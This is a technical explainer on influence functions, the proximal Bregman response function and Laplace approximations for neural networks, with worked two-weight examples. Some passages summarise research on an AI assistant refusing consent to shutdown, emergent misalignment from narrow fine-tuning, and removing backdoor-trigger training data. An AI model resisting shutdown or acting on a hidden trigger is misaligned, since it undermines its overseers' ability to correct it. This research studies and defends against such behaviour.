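| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 deletions, a correlation must exceed roughly 0.44 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, so most of the retraining results are indistinguishable from no correlation. The multilayer perceptron's −0.55 is weak evidence that the estimates are negatively correlated with the effects of retraining. The Pearson correlations with the PBRF are far above the threshold, but a high Pearson correlation can come from a few large effects, and LeNet's rank correlation is only 0.52.

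The same pattern held for regression, image reconstruction and a small language model. For most networks, linearization and solver errors were at least ten times smaller than the gaps. All five sources were small for logistic regression with weight decay, where the classical assumptions hold. Unlike Basu and colleagues, Bae and colleagues found no strong relationship with depth. Removing more examples at once sharply increased the linearization error.

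Their damping results show the limits of this kind of validation. More damping reduced the linearization and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. A user can therefore improve agreement with the PBRF by raising λ, even as the PBRF moves further from retraining. High agreement shows only that the software approximates the PBRF well. Bae and colleagues defend the PBRF as a useful target by arguing that people mostly use influence functions for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples, which do not depend on exact retraining. Developers can also compute the PBRF directly when they compare faster approximations.

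### An invertible Hessian in place of convexity

Schioppa and colleagues keep the original loss and examine which assumptions the derivation needs. They identify five doubtful ones: that the loss is convex, that its Hessian is not degenerate, that one can ignore the path training takes, that the effects of successive steps add up (in TracIn), and that the final weights change linearly with ε. They find ways to address the first four but not the last.

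Convexity is the easiest assumption to replace, since an invertible Hessian is enough near the trained weights. Setting the gradient to zero gives one equation per weight, and the implicit function theorem guarantees a unique nearby solution if the matrix of derivatives of these equations, here the Hessian, is invertible. The Hessian can therefore have negative eigenvalues but not zero ones. If the known solution is a minimum with an invertible Hessian, the Hessian's eigenvalues are all positive and stay positive for small ε, so the nearby solution is a minimum too.

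The theorem also covers a run that stopped early, by following the point where the leftover gradient keeps its old value. In the two-weight example, that point moves so that the slope changes at +6g, as the undamped formula predicts. This is mathematically correct, but no training procedure is designed to find such a point. The approach in effect subtracts the leftover gradient in weight space, whereas the PBRF subtracts it in prediction space. Only the PBRF gives a sensible answer in this example.

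When the Hessian is singular, Schioppa and colleagues hold the weights fixed along the flat directions and apply the theorem to the remaining directions. They find the directions of strongest curvature with Arnoldi iteration, a numerical method. On the valley floor of the two-weight model, only the direction up the walls remains, and the formula without damping gives the slope's exact response.

We can't tell from a result for "small ε" whether deleting a particular set of examples counts as small. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) gives conditions for an actual deletion. Its main subject is the Newton step, which differs from the influence formula by computing the Hessian from only the retained examples. For regression through the origin, this change makes the answer exact.

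Earlier proofs assumed strong convexity, meaning that the curvature exceeds some fixed positive number everywhere. Even logistic regression can violate this, because its curvature falls off exponentially as the weights grow. Rubinstein and Hopkins require a curvature of at least m only within a distance r of the point where the Newton step lands. If the Hessian changes little along the step, the gradient at that point is at most some small γ. Within r, the slope in any direction away from the point rises by at least m per unit of distance, so the loss can only increase beyond a distance of γ/m. If γ/m is less than r, a minimum therefore lies within γ/m of the landing point.

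Influence estimates approximate the minimum that the trained parameters would move to if a training example were removed or reweighted. If the loss is convex everywhere, this minimum is the model that retraining would produce. In a network, it is only a nearby minimum, and retraining may reach a different one. The estimate also requires the loss to curve upward in every direction around the trained parameters. A flat valley violates this condition because the curvature along it is zero.

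Influence functions can also be inaccurate in convex models with many parameters, so not every failure in a large model is due to non-convexity. For logistic regression with d Gaussian inputs, n examples and k random deletions, Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that the Newton step's error scales as kd/n². When d is much larger than k, the influence estimate's error is larger than the Newton step's by a factor of about √(d/k), ignoring logarithms. They assume that both k and d are much smaller than √n.

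### Diverging training runs

An invertible Hessian guarantees that a suitable point exists nearby. It does not guarantee that training on the changed data will end there. To study this, let rₜ be the derivative of the weights after t steps with respect to ε. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ)rₜ − η∇L(z, θₜ),

where Hₜ is the Hessian at that step. TracIn adds up the gradient terms and omits the factor I − ηHₜ, which carries earlier changes forward. In a direction with curvature h this factor is 1 − ηh. Positive curvature shrinks an earlier change, provided the learning rate is not too large. Negative curvature enlarges it. With h = −5, about the smallest eigenvalue that Schioppa and colleagues measured in their ResNet, and a learning rate of 0.01, a change in that direction would grow by 5% per step, or about 130-fold in 100 steps.

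The distance between a run on the original loss and a run on the changed loss has a proven upper bound that is proportional to ε but grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates. On its own, this bound proves little about networks, because it depends on the size of the curvature but not its sign. It grows just as fast for a convex loss, even though gradient descent with small steps pulls the two runs together in that case.

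The experiments are more persuasive. Schioppa and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT to classify sentence sentiment and trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10. Starting from an intermediate checkpoint, they gave 16 examples extra weight and kept the data order and all other random choices fixed. The distance between the original and reweighted runs grew exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly.

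The derivative still exists for any fixed number of training steps. But the faster the runs separate, the smaller the range of ε over which a linear approximation is accurate, and removing an example means setting ε to −1/n, which may fall outside that range. The researchers also reduced the weight of 32 training examples, one at a time, and tracked the loss on 16 test examples. For BERT, after a few steps, influence scores predicted the changes in loss well, but the correlation soon fell to around zero. For ResNet, the correlation started lower and declined steadily.

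Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence estimates predict the effect of only a limited amount of further training. This is the most serious of the five limits they identify, and a better matrix inverse would not remove it. They also found a use for the estimates within this limit. To correct a wrong prediction, they relabelled the 50 examples that most supported it and took at most 50 training steps. For BERT, this worked much better than relabelling random examples, but for ResNet it improved the success rate by only 2%.

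### Influence functions as a limit of training

Mlodozeniec and colleagues start from the same recursion and reach a more favourable result. Unrolled differentiation applies the recursion along an entire training run, using the actual batches. It gives the sensitivity of the final weights directly, without assuming that they minimise anything, but it requires a lot of computation for long runs.

Along one direction near a minimum, with constant curvature h and example gradient g, the recursion becomes rₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηh)rₜ − ηg. The effect of r's earlier values decays, and r settles at −g/h, which is the influence formula. In a flat direction, h is zero and the factor 1 − ηh equals 1, so the effects of earlier steps remain.

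Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a general version for stochastic gradient descent. With probability one, the response approaches −H⁺∇L(z, θ*) plus some component in the flat directions. Here H⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which inverts the Hessian in its curved directions and ignores the flat ones. (Bayesian influence functions avoid the inverse by sampling.) Convexity plays no part in the proof, but several other assumptions do:

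- The Hessian and the example's gradient are bounded and do not change abruptly.
- The learning rates shrink towards zero, slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite.
- The weights and their response stay bounded, and the run ends at a local minimum. At a saddle point the response diverges.
- Paths that start near the minima converge to them fast enough, and the non-zero eigenvalues at the minima stay above a fixed positive number.
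- The example's gradient has no component in the flat directions.

A long training run may satisfy these conditions only loosely. ReLU networks have kinks where the Hessian does not exist. At a learning rate of 0.01, a direction with curvature 0.001 needs about 100,000 steps before the old value of r falls by a factor of e. Nearly flat directions may therefore not settle in any run of practical length.

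The assumption about the example's gradient is mild for symmetries such as the product ab, because every example's loss is constant along that valley. It is more restrictive when we ask about adding new data. Suppose a linear model has two inputs, but the second input is zero throughout the training set, so the loss is flat in the second weight. If we add an example whose second input is 1 and give it any positive weight in the loss, training will eventually move the model's second weight until it fits the example exactly. The derivative of the model's second weight with respect to the example's weight in the loss is therefore infinite at zero. The PBRF gives a finite response along this direction, equal to the gradient divided by λ, so its size depends on the damping the user chooses.

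In a small network trained to predict the strength of concrete, the predictions of the influence formula and unrolled differentiation had a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. The flat directions had almost no effect on the measured outputs. Both findings support the theorem, but they come from a much smaller problem than the language models discussed below.

The theorem is consistent with the divergence that Schioppa and colleagues measured. It applies to runs that settle into a minimum, where positive curvature shrinks earlier disturbances, whereas their experiments followed ordinary training for a finite time. The theorem also concerns a derivative along one run, which does not indicate whether deleting an example would send training to a different minimum.

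### Noise in leave-one-out tests

Training runs on the same data differ by chance, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat a data set as determining a distribution of trained models. They define an example's influence as the change in that distribution when the example is removed. This definition includes effects other than a change in the mean. On MNIST, they found examples whose removal reduces the variation between runs while barely changing the mean.

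It also changes how to interpret failed leave-one-out tests, which they describe as "not broken, just noisy". Suppose deleting an example shifts the average test loss by a tenth of its standard deviation between runs. Detecting that shift with 80% probability at the 5% significance level would take about 1,570 runs with the example and as many without it. Comparing one run with the example to one without it will mostly measure chance, so even a perfect estimate of the average effect would correlate poorly with the measured difference.

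The statistical point is sound, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that common attribution methods can approximate the leave-one-out distribution in a small experiment. Noise explains why the old tests could not confirm the estimates, but it does not show that the estimates are correct. Confirming them for a large network would still require many retraining runs, and nobody has yet shown that the approximation holds at that scale.

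### Applying the PBRF to large language models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applies the formula to models of up to 52 billion parameters and uses the PBRF to justify doing so. The classical response is undefined for a large model because the model has no unique minimum and developers do not train it to convergence, whereas the PBRF exists for any weights as long as λ is positive.

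The matrix G is far too large to store. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its block of G has 16 trillion entries. Grosse and colleagues use an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It treats layers as independent and, within each layer, treats the inputs as independent of the gradients at the outputs. The block then factors into one matrix for the 1,000 inputs and one for the 4,000 outputs, which together have 17 million entries. EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors of this product but re-estimates the curvature along each one from data. Damping adds λ to every estimate, and the result is then simple to invert. In their tests against the PBRF, EK-FAC was about as accurate as the older iterative method and much faster.

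Grosse and colleagues examine a conversation in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training passages only had words such as "continue" and "existing" in common with the conversation. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay, and the next described a man struggling to survive in a desert. The researchers interpret this and similar results as evidence that such responses come from imitation rather than sophisticated planning.

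The PBRF supports the narrower conclusion that giving the Hal scene slightly more weight, while holding the model's other predictions nearly fixed, would make the refusal more likely. It does not follow that a model trained without the scene would have consented. Influence was spread over many passages, so deleting a handful might change little. The calculations also used the pretrained model, although a fine-tuned assistant had written the refusal. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They checked their algorithm against the PBRF but did not test how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena of interest, and they expect it to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits in the network.

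Papers now routinely use the PBRF to justify influence estimates. For example, *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) cites it when using influence scores to weight examples for activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations as it runs. The paper also notes that as λ grows without limit, the ranking becomes that of plain gradient similarity, which does not use curvature.

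### Simpler scores

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI and collaborators, tests how much is lost when influence estimates ignore curvature. It replaces the test loss in the influence formula with the activation of a concept vector, a direction inside the network that tracks a trait such as "evil". It then sets two matrices in the formula to the identity. The first is the Hessian, which removes the inverse, and the second is a matrix that links the test input to the training input. This leaves a product of the concept vector and the loss gradient at one layer.

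Further simplification gives two scores that need no gradients. Projection Difference compares how strongly the concept vector responds to the training answer and to the model's own answer. Vector Filter uses only the training answer. None of the steps has an error bound.

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on four data sets in which half the examples were harmless and half contained material such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Training on such narrow data can cause emergent misalignment, which is harmful behaviour on unrelated prompts. They removed the highest-scoring examples, fine-tuned again and had another language model rate the result. Concept Influence reduced the "evil" trait most on every data set. The faster scores did about as well as ordinary influence functions in many settings. For 1,000 examples, Vector Filter took 57 seconds, Projection Difference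 142 and influence functions 1,161.

Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions use the same approximate inverse Hessian and take about the same compute, so the advantage of Concept Influence must come from measuring a better target. The scores that take little compute were also competitive, which suggests that curvature contributed little to this task, although the search is fairly easy when half of each data set is misaligned.

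In the two-weight model, a crude influence score can have the wrong magnitude and still rank examples correctly. With the Hessian set to the identity, the multiplier has size 2 at weights (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), although the correct size is 1 in both cases. Every example in a given network gets the same multiplier, so the ranking is still perfect. Real networks have many directions with different curvatures, so a correct ranking is not guaranteed, which is why removing the examples and retraining was the right test.

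### Choosing the counterfactual

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that many disagreements between attribution methods come from comparing different quantities. An influence score is well defined only once we specify which behaviour to measure, how the example is changed, and how the model is trained after that change. The gaps that Bae and colleagues identified all concern the last of these.

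The clearest evidence comes from logistic regression with weight decay, where the loss is strongly convex and so has one minimum. Ranking examples by the effect of one gradient step gave an order almost unrelated to the one from the inverse-Hessian formula. Removing an example and giving it extra weight also produced different rankings, even though both effects were computed exactly. So convexity makes retraining well defined, but it does not single out one correct definition of influence.

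The choice of target behaviour greatly affected how well methods detected wrong labels, and no target was best for every method. Li and colleagues mislabelled a fifth of CIFAR-10 and scored each method by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is about 0.2 for random guessing and 1 for perfect detection. Switching the target from the loss on trusted images to the network's raw output for the correct class raised TracIn's score from 0.349 to 0.602 but lowered an inverse-Hessian method's score from 0.535 to 0.421.

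Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, directly measured the effect of a single example in pre-training. They trained 32 language models of 124 million parameters, four for each of eight random seeds. At step 200 of 9,536, they replaced one row of a 256-row batch in three of the four models for each seed, inserting a different 194-token passage in each (a token is a word or part of one). The fourth model saw the original data. Models with the same seed were identical bit for bit until that step, and training was deterministic afterwards.

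Two of the passages were fluent prose. Fifty steps after seeing one of them, models predicted it better than models that had seen the other. The difference was 0.039 nats of loss per token for one passage and 0.044 for the other, with the same sign in all eight seeds. By the end of training, neither difference was detectable. This is good evidence that the 0.039 effect decayed, since an effect of that size would probably have shown up. The final measurement for the other passage was too noisy to detect a difference of 0.044 reliably, so that effect may have survived.

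The weights, by contrast, moved further apart during training. For one of the prose passages, the distance between a changed model and its unchanged twin averaged 1.4 after 50 steps, 220 around the middle of training and 237 at the end. That final distance was nearly half the distance between models with different seeds. It was about the same when the inserted passage consisted of random characters, and the divergence reflected almost nothing of what the passage said. Schioppa and colleagues described this divergence, although here it levelled off.

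Speck and Shepard's experiment illustrates how much two reasonable counterfactuals can differ. The PBRF of a finished model describes the effect of giving the passage more weight now, whereas they measured the effect that remained from one exposure to it more than 9,000 steps earlier. They did not compute influence estimates, and they tested only one model size and one early exposure.

### Safety questions that need retraining

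The PBRF works well for finding suspicious examples for a person to inspect, because a false alarm wastes only a little time and the examples need only rank highly. When a short list will decide what to delete, it can be checked by fine-tuning again without those examples, which takes a manageable amount of compute. Li and colleagues did this with a model that gave wrong answers when a hidden trigger appeared in certain contexts. Removing the tenth of the data that their best method ranked highest cut the trigger's success rate from 80.9% to about 5%. This shows that the list caught enough of the harmful data, but it does not validate each example's score.

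Explaining where a behaviour came from is harder. The PBRF can give evidence against simple copying, for example when the influential passages share a theme with the output but few words. But the claim that science fiction caused a model to resist shutdown is about how the model would behave if it had been trained without science fiction, so testing it requires training that model or a smaller stand-in. The test should remove the whole genre, because influence may be spread over thousands of passages. Adding up the passages' individual scores can't replace this test, because linearization error grew quickly with the amount of data removed.

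By definition, unlearning aims to produce a model that resembles one retrained without the deleted data. The PBRF instead penalises departures from the current model's predictions, including its prediction on the example in question. Rubinstein and Hopkins describe unlearning algorithms that add enough random noise to hide the attribution method's error. Their guarantee therefore depends on a bound on that error, and the available bounds are for convex problems. A large change in the weights doesn't show that unlearning has worked either, since random characters also produced one.

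Developers choosing data for a new pre-training run also need a cold-start answer, averaged over several seeds. Speck and Shepard trained 32 small models at 9.8 hours each, over 300 hours of computing, to study three short passages. For a frontier model, such tests are feasible only on much smaller models or on large groups of examples, and either choice requires an assumption about how the result carries over. To find out when a capability formed, researchers have to intervene during training and measure at several checkpoints, not just retrain to the end, because an effect can be clear after 50 steps and undetectable in the finished model.

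## Laplace approximations of neural network posteriors

A trained network gives one prediction for each input, with no indication of how firmly the data determined its weights. A Bayesian would instead average the predictions of all plausible weight settings, in proportion to their posterior probability. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a network of realistic size, so the Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with the inverse of a Hessian as its covariance.

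Influence estimates use the same inverse Hessian and can usually ignore flat directions, but a Laplace approximation gives those directions the largest variance.

### Deriving the approximation

Let U(θ) be the negative logarithm of the posterior, up to a constant. It is the sum of the losses on the n training examples plus a term from the prior. For a Gaussian prior with precision τ (one divided by its variance), that term is ½τ‖θ‖², which is the same as weight decay. Training with weight decay is therefore a search for the minimum of U, which is the peak of the posterior. Call the result θ*. To second order,

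U(θ) ≈ U(θ*) + ∇U(θ*)ᵀ(θ − θ*) + ½(θ − θ*)ᵀA(θ − θ*),

where A is the Hessian of U at θ*. At a peak the gradient is zero, and the middle term disappears. The posterior is proportional to e^(−U), so what remains is a Gaussian with mean θ* and covariance A⁻¹.

If training stopped early, the gradient is not zero and the linear term remains. The quadratic then has its minimum at θ* − A⁻¹∇U(θ*), one Newton step away from the trained weights. Software that centres the Gaussian on the trained weights omits this shift.

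A must also be positive definite. The Gaussian would be infinitely wide along a direction with zero curvature, and e^(−U) would grow without limit along one with negative curvature. In either case there would be no probability distribution. The prior adds τ to every eigenvalue, as damping does, but τ is also part of the model. Most users replace the Hessian of the losses with the Gauss-Newton matrix, so that any positive τ is enough to make A positive definite.

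The Gaussian is accurate only if the terms beyond second order are small across the width of the posterior. That width shrinks like 1/√n, while the third derivative of U grows like n, so the cubic term is about n × n^(−3/2), or 1/√n. Schillings, Sprungk and Wacker (2019), in *On the Convergence of the Laplace Approximation*, prove that for a fixed number of parameters, the Hellinger distance between the posterior and its Laplace approximation also shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. Hellinger distance is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The proof assumes that the loss has a unique minimum with a positive definite Hessian, and that the loss per example is higher by some fixed margin away from that minimum. It does not require the loss to be convex.

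The Laplace approximation does not require a correct model. The theorem behind it takes the data as given and uses the curvature at the fitted parameters, so it does not involve a true parameter value. But the theorem only establishes that the Gaussian is close to the posterior, which can itself be too narrow if the model is wrong.

A convex loss doesn't guarantee a good Laplace approximation when data are scarce. Suppose a logistic regression with one weight w classifies ten identical examples correctly whenever w is positive, so the loss is 10·log(1 + e^(−w)), and the prior precision is 0.1. The posterior peaks at w = 3.36, and the Laplace approximation is a Gaussian centred there with a standard deviation of about 1.5. At w = 0, where the classifier is no better than chance, the Gaussian's density is 9% of its peak value, but the posterior's is only 0.24% of its peak. *Riemannian Laplace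 approximations for Bayesian neural networks* (Bergamin, Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues, 2023) shows the same effect in an example with two weights, where a draw from the Gaussian could be a poor classifier even though the data were easy to separate.

### Several peaks

A Laplace approximation fits one Gaussian around one peak of the posterior. With a Gaussian prior, the two-weight model y = abx has two peaks, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. The weights at both peaks give the same function, so a Gaussian around either peak gives the same predictions. The only error is that an estimate of the total probability is too small by a factor of two. The peaks that come from reordering hidden units are harmless for the same reason.

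Posterior peaks that correspond to different functions are a problem for the Laplace approximation because it fits a Gaussian around only one peak. If two training runs fit the data equally well but disagree about a new input, their disagreement is part of the uncertainty, and the Gaussian leaves it out. Deep ensembles, which train several networks from different starting points and compare their predictions, can reveal some of this disagreement.

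### From MacKay to Kronecker factors

Antorán Cabiscol (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning*, credits David MacKay with bringing this approach to neural networks in 1992. MacKay extended methods that already existed for linear models, and called the result the evidence framework. The name comes from a second use of the same expansion. Integrating the Gaussian gives an estimate of the evidence, the probability of the data averaged over the prior:

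log p(data) ≈ −U(θ*) + (d/2) log 2π − ½ log det A,

where d is the number of weights and U now includes all the constants. One can choose the prior precision by maximising this estimate, without setting aside any data for validation. (BIC comes from keeping only the terms that grow with n.)

Like the curvature matrix in influence functions, A is too large to store for a big network. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) describes the development from MacKay's work to the methods that made the calculation practical. One of the most important is from *A Scalable Laplace Approximation for Neural Networks* (Ritter, Botev and Barber, 2018). It factors each layer's part of the matrix into two small matrices, as Grosse and colleagues later did for influence functions. On data unlike the training set, this method gave better uncertainty estimates than a diagonal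 Laplace approximation, which ignores all correlations between weights, and than dropout, which switches units off at random. It was also more robust to simple adversarial attacks.

Ritter and colleagues say an advantage of their method is that it leaves training unchanged, so developers can add error bars to a network already in production. But the expansion assumes that the network's weights are at a local maximum of the posterior, which is seldom true of production networks.

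Factoring the matrix also weakens the theoretical justification. Schillings and colleagues prove that a Gaussian with the right centre but the wrong covariance generally fails to converge to the posterior, even with unlimited data. In high dimensions, small errors add up. If the variance is 20% too large in each of 1,000 independent directions, the overlap between the two distributions is 0.998 in any one direction but 0.13 overall, on the scale that underlies the Hellinger distance, where identical distributions overlap by 1 and disjoint ones by 0. Predictions may still be fine, since each one averages over many directions, but the theorem no longer guarantees this.

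### Why sampled networks underfit

Bergamin and colleagues note that the obvious way to use the Gaussian, drawing many weight settings from it and averaging their predictions, usually works badly even for small models. They cite reports of the problem from 2001 and from Ritter and colleagues. The sampled networks underfit, meaning they fit the training data much worse than the trained network does.

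The two-weight model shows why. Its data are 100 examples with a mean squared input of 1, and the noise variance and prior precision are both 1. If the least-squares slope is 1.01, the posterior has a peak at (1, 1), because the prior pulls the slope down by 0.01. At this peak, the Gauss-Newton matrix has eigenvalue 200 across the valley, in the direction (1, 1), and 0 along the valley, in the direction (1, −1). Adding the prior precision raises these to 201 and 1.

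The Gaussian therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.07 across the valley and 1 along it, where the second value comes entirely from the prior. Moving one standard deviation along (1, −1) takes the parameters from (1, 1) to about (1.71, 0.29) and lowers the slope ab from 1 to 0.5. The data determine the slope to within a standard deviation of about 0.1, so a slope of 0.5 is five standard deviations from the right answer. Over many draws, the slope averages 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.71, and about 16% of the sampled models have a negative slope.

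Using the exact Hessian helps only a little. Its eigenvalue along the valley is 2, so a one-standard-deviation step takes the slope to 0.75. More data does not help. With 10,000 examples, the variance across the valley shrinks a hundredfold, but the variance along it stays the same, and the average sampled slope is still 0.5.

A Laplace approximation can be exact even when a model has a flat direction. The model y = (a + b)x has one, and with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior its posterior is exactly Gaussian. The data do not constrain a − b, so keeping the prior's variance in that direction is correct, and no step in that direction changes the slope. The best-fitting parameters of this model form a straight line, whereas those of y = abx form a hyperbola. Schillings and colleagues prove more generally that, as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the set of best-fitting parameters,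 while its Laplace approximation concentrates on a flat subspace tangent to that set. The two can agree in the limit only if the set is itself flat. In their example, the best-fitting parameters form a parabola, and the approximation did not converge as n grew.

The problem is worse in wider networks. A linear network with one input, one output and 100 hidden units has a slope that is the sum of 100 products of two weights. With the same data and prior, the Gauss-Newton matrix has 199 flat directions, and the sampled slopes have a standard deviation of about 10, even though the data determine the slope to within about 0.1.

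Practitioners often deal with this by raising the prior precision after training, choosing the value that gives the best validation score or the highest evidence. Bergamin and colleagues observe that this step has been crucial to good results, though it has no theoretical justification. In the two-weight model, raising τ from 1 to 10 reduces the average drop in slope from 0.5 to 0.05. But it also shrinks the error bars by a factor of about three where the data provide no information, and wide error bars were correct there.

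### Predicting with a linear network

A better repair changes the prediction and keeps the Gaussian. Replace the network by its first-order expansion in the weights,

f_lin(x, θ) = f(x, θ*) + J(x)(θ − θ*),

where J(x) is the derivative of the output with respect to the weights. The function is still non-linear in the input x, but it is linear in θ. If θ has covariance A⁻¹, the variance of the prediction is J(x)A⁻¹J(x)ᵀ. A direction that changes no prediction to first order is one where J is zero, so its variance drops out however large it is.

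In the two-weight model at (1, 1), J is x times (1, 1). The linear slope changes only across the valley, so the steps along the valley that ruined the samples now have no effect. The slope's variance is 2/201, which gives a standard deviation of 0.0998.

MacKay had already proposed this in 1992, but the explanation came much later. Bergamin and colleagues credit Khan and colleagues (2019) and Immer and colleagues (2021) with proving that the Gauss-Newton matrix is the exact Hessian for the linear model. This holds because the second derivatives that the matrix leaves out are zero for a linear function. Sampling from the ordinary Laplace approximation mixed two models, taking the curvature from the linear one and the predictions from the non-linear one.

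With a Gaussian prior and the usual losses, U for the linear model is strictly convex. For regression with Gaussian noise, the posterior is exactly Gaussian at any sample size, so the large-sample assumption is no longer needed. For classification, the Gaussian is still an approximation, but the posterior has a single peak. Linearised Laplace thus meets the theory's conditions by changing the model, much as the PBRF made influence estimates correct by redefining what they estimate. No theorem justifies treating the linear model's uncertainty as the network's.

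Convexity also makes the calculation possible at scale. Exact inference in the linear model takes time that grows with the cube of either the number of weights or the number of examples times outputs. Antorán Cabiscol applied the method to a ResNet-50 with 25 million weights, trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs with 1,000 output classes, so the number of examples times outputs was 1.2 billion. He avoided the cubic calculation by turning sampling into optimisation. Each sample is drawn by taking random weights from the prior, generating random targets from the noise distribution, and minimising a squared loss that penalises distance from both. For a linear model, the minimiser has exactly the same distribution as the posterior's deviation from its mean. The loss is convex and has only one minimum, so ordinary stochastic gradient descent can find it. According to the thesis, no one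 had previously done Bayesian inference at this scale without treating some of the weights as independent.

### Trained weights that are not a peak

Linearised Laplace still assumes that the weights it expands around are a peak of the posterior. Antorán Cabiscol found that this assumption conflicts with the standard practices of stochastic optimisation, early stopping and normalisation layers when the model evidence is used to choose settings such as the prior precision.

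The earlier run of the two-weight model stopped at a = b with ab = 0.3, although the least-squares slope was 1. With 100 examples and a prior precision of 1, as before, the linear model built at that point is not at its own minimum, because it can reach a slope of 0.98 by moving its weights. Evaluating the evidence formula at the stopped weights leaves out the remaining gradient, which makes the log evidence 23.4 too low and the evidence too low by a factor of more than ten billion.

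This large error matters because it varies with the prior precision τ. Maximising the formula at the stopped weights selects a τ of about 1.6, while the linear model's actual evidence is highest at about 0.36. For inputs that the training data do not cover, the error bars at 1.6 are less than half as wide as those at 0.36.

The fix is to keep the network's derivatives at the weights where training stopped but evaluate the evidence at the linear model's minimum. This requires solving a convex problem after training, but no further training of the network.

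Normalisation layers cause a more basic difficulty. They rescale the signals inside a network to a standard size, so multiplying the weights that feed into a normalisation layer by any positive k leaves the output unchanged. But weight decay favours a smaller k, so the posterior has no peak at any positive scale and longer training cannot find one. Multiplying these weights by k also divides the derivative of the output with respect to them by k. Doubling them therefore cuts the variance they contribute for unfamiliar inputs to a quarter, even though the network computes the same function. Antorán Cabiscol uses a separate prior for each layer. If one layer's weights double, maximising the evidence then gives that layer a precision one quarter as large, which cancels the change in variance. A single precision shared by all the layers cannot do this.

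### Dependence on the parameterisation

The normalisation problem is one case of a general weakness of the Laplace approximation. *Deterministic approximations*, a chapter of university course notes, warns that the approximation is not invariant to reparameterisation, so writing the same model in different coordinates can change the answer. In the two-weight model, an analyst who works with the single parameter w = ab gets a slope of about 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, while sampling in terms of a and b gives an average slope of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.71. Teaching slides from the Technical University of Denmark use another tiny network, in which two weight settings compute the same function but one is likely and the other unlikely under the approximate posterior.

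Linearisation removes the dependence only for predictions that the data determine. For example, we can give the two-weight model a second input z that is zero in every training example, so that the model becomes y = a(bx + dz). At weights (a, b, d) = (1, 1, 0) and with the same 100 examples, the linear model's prediction for x = 1, z = 0 has a standard deviation of 0.1. For x = 0, z = 1, the standard deviation is 1, because only the prior limits d. The error bar should be wider for this second input, which is unfamiliar to the model.

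The weights (10, 0.1, 0) and (0.1, 10, 0) compute the same function. The standard deviation for the familiar input is about 0.1 with either set of weights. For the unfamiliar input, it is 10 with the first set and 0.1 with the second, so with the second set the unfamiliar input looks as safe as anything in the training set.

A prior that treats all weights alike favours balanced weights, so a run that reached a true peak would end with a and b of equal size. But gradient descent moves along a valley floor only as fast as weight decay pushes it, and many runs stop long before reaching the peak. Assuming a true peak therefore removes the gradient from the expansion and also picks one of many equivalent weight settings. The error bars for unfamiliar inputs depend on which setting is picked.

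### Following the curve of the posterior

Bergamin and colleagues start from the same diagnosis but keep the non-linear network. They attribute the problem to applying the Gaussian in a weight space where a straight line soon leaves the region of low loss, not to the Gaussian itself.

They measure distance along the graph of U, a curved surface above the space of weights. A small step δ then has squared length ‖δ‖² + (∇U·δ)², so a step up a steep wall counts as long. To draw a sample, they take a step from the ordinary Laplace Gaussian as a starting velocity and follow a geodesic, the curved-surface equivalent of a straight line, for one unit of time. In the two-weight model, the ordinary sample leaves (1, 1) along the tangent and ends on the valley wall. A geodesic with the same starting velocity would bend with the hyperbola, and the slope would stay near 1.

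Each sample requires solving a differential equation, which takes repeated passes through the data. This is feasible because, with their metric, the equation needs only gradients and Hessian-vector products. In their experiments, the method consistently improved on the ordinary Laplace approximation and depended less on the choice of prior, as one would expect if post hoc tuning had mainly been compensating for bad samples.

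They keep the other assumptions. The starting velocities have the same covariance as before, so the method still needs a peak and a positive definite matrix. They also report that when the method is combined with linearisation and the geodesics use the full training set, the samples can stay so close to the trained weights that they vary too little. Computing each geodesic on a different random batch restores some variation, but then the width of the error bars depends partly on the batch size, which is unrelated to the posterior.

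### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

For safety, the most direct use of these error bars is to recognise inputs that the training data do not cover, so that a system can defer to a person. In the example with z, the network's derivative at the new input points in a direction that the training examples left undetermined, and the prior's variance in that direction widens the error bar.

The linearised error bar can be too narrow even with the right prior and a true peak. Suppose a new input switches off every hidden unit of a one-layer ReLU network. Small changes to any weight except the output bias then have no effect on the output, so J is zero for those weights and the error bar can be narrow however unusual the input is. A large enough change to the weights would switch a unit on, but a first-order expansion cannot represent that.

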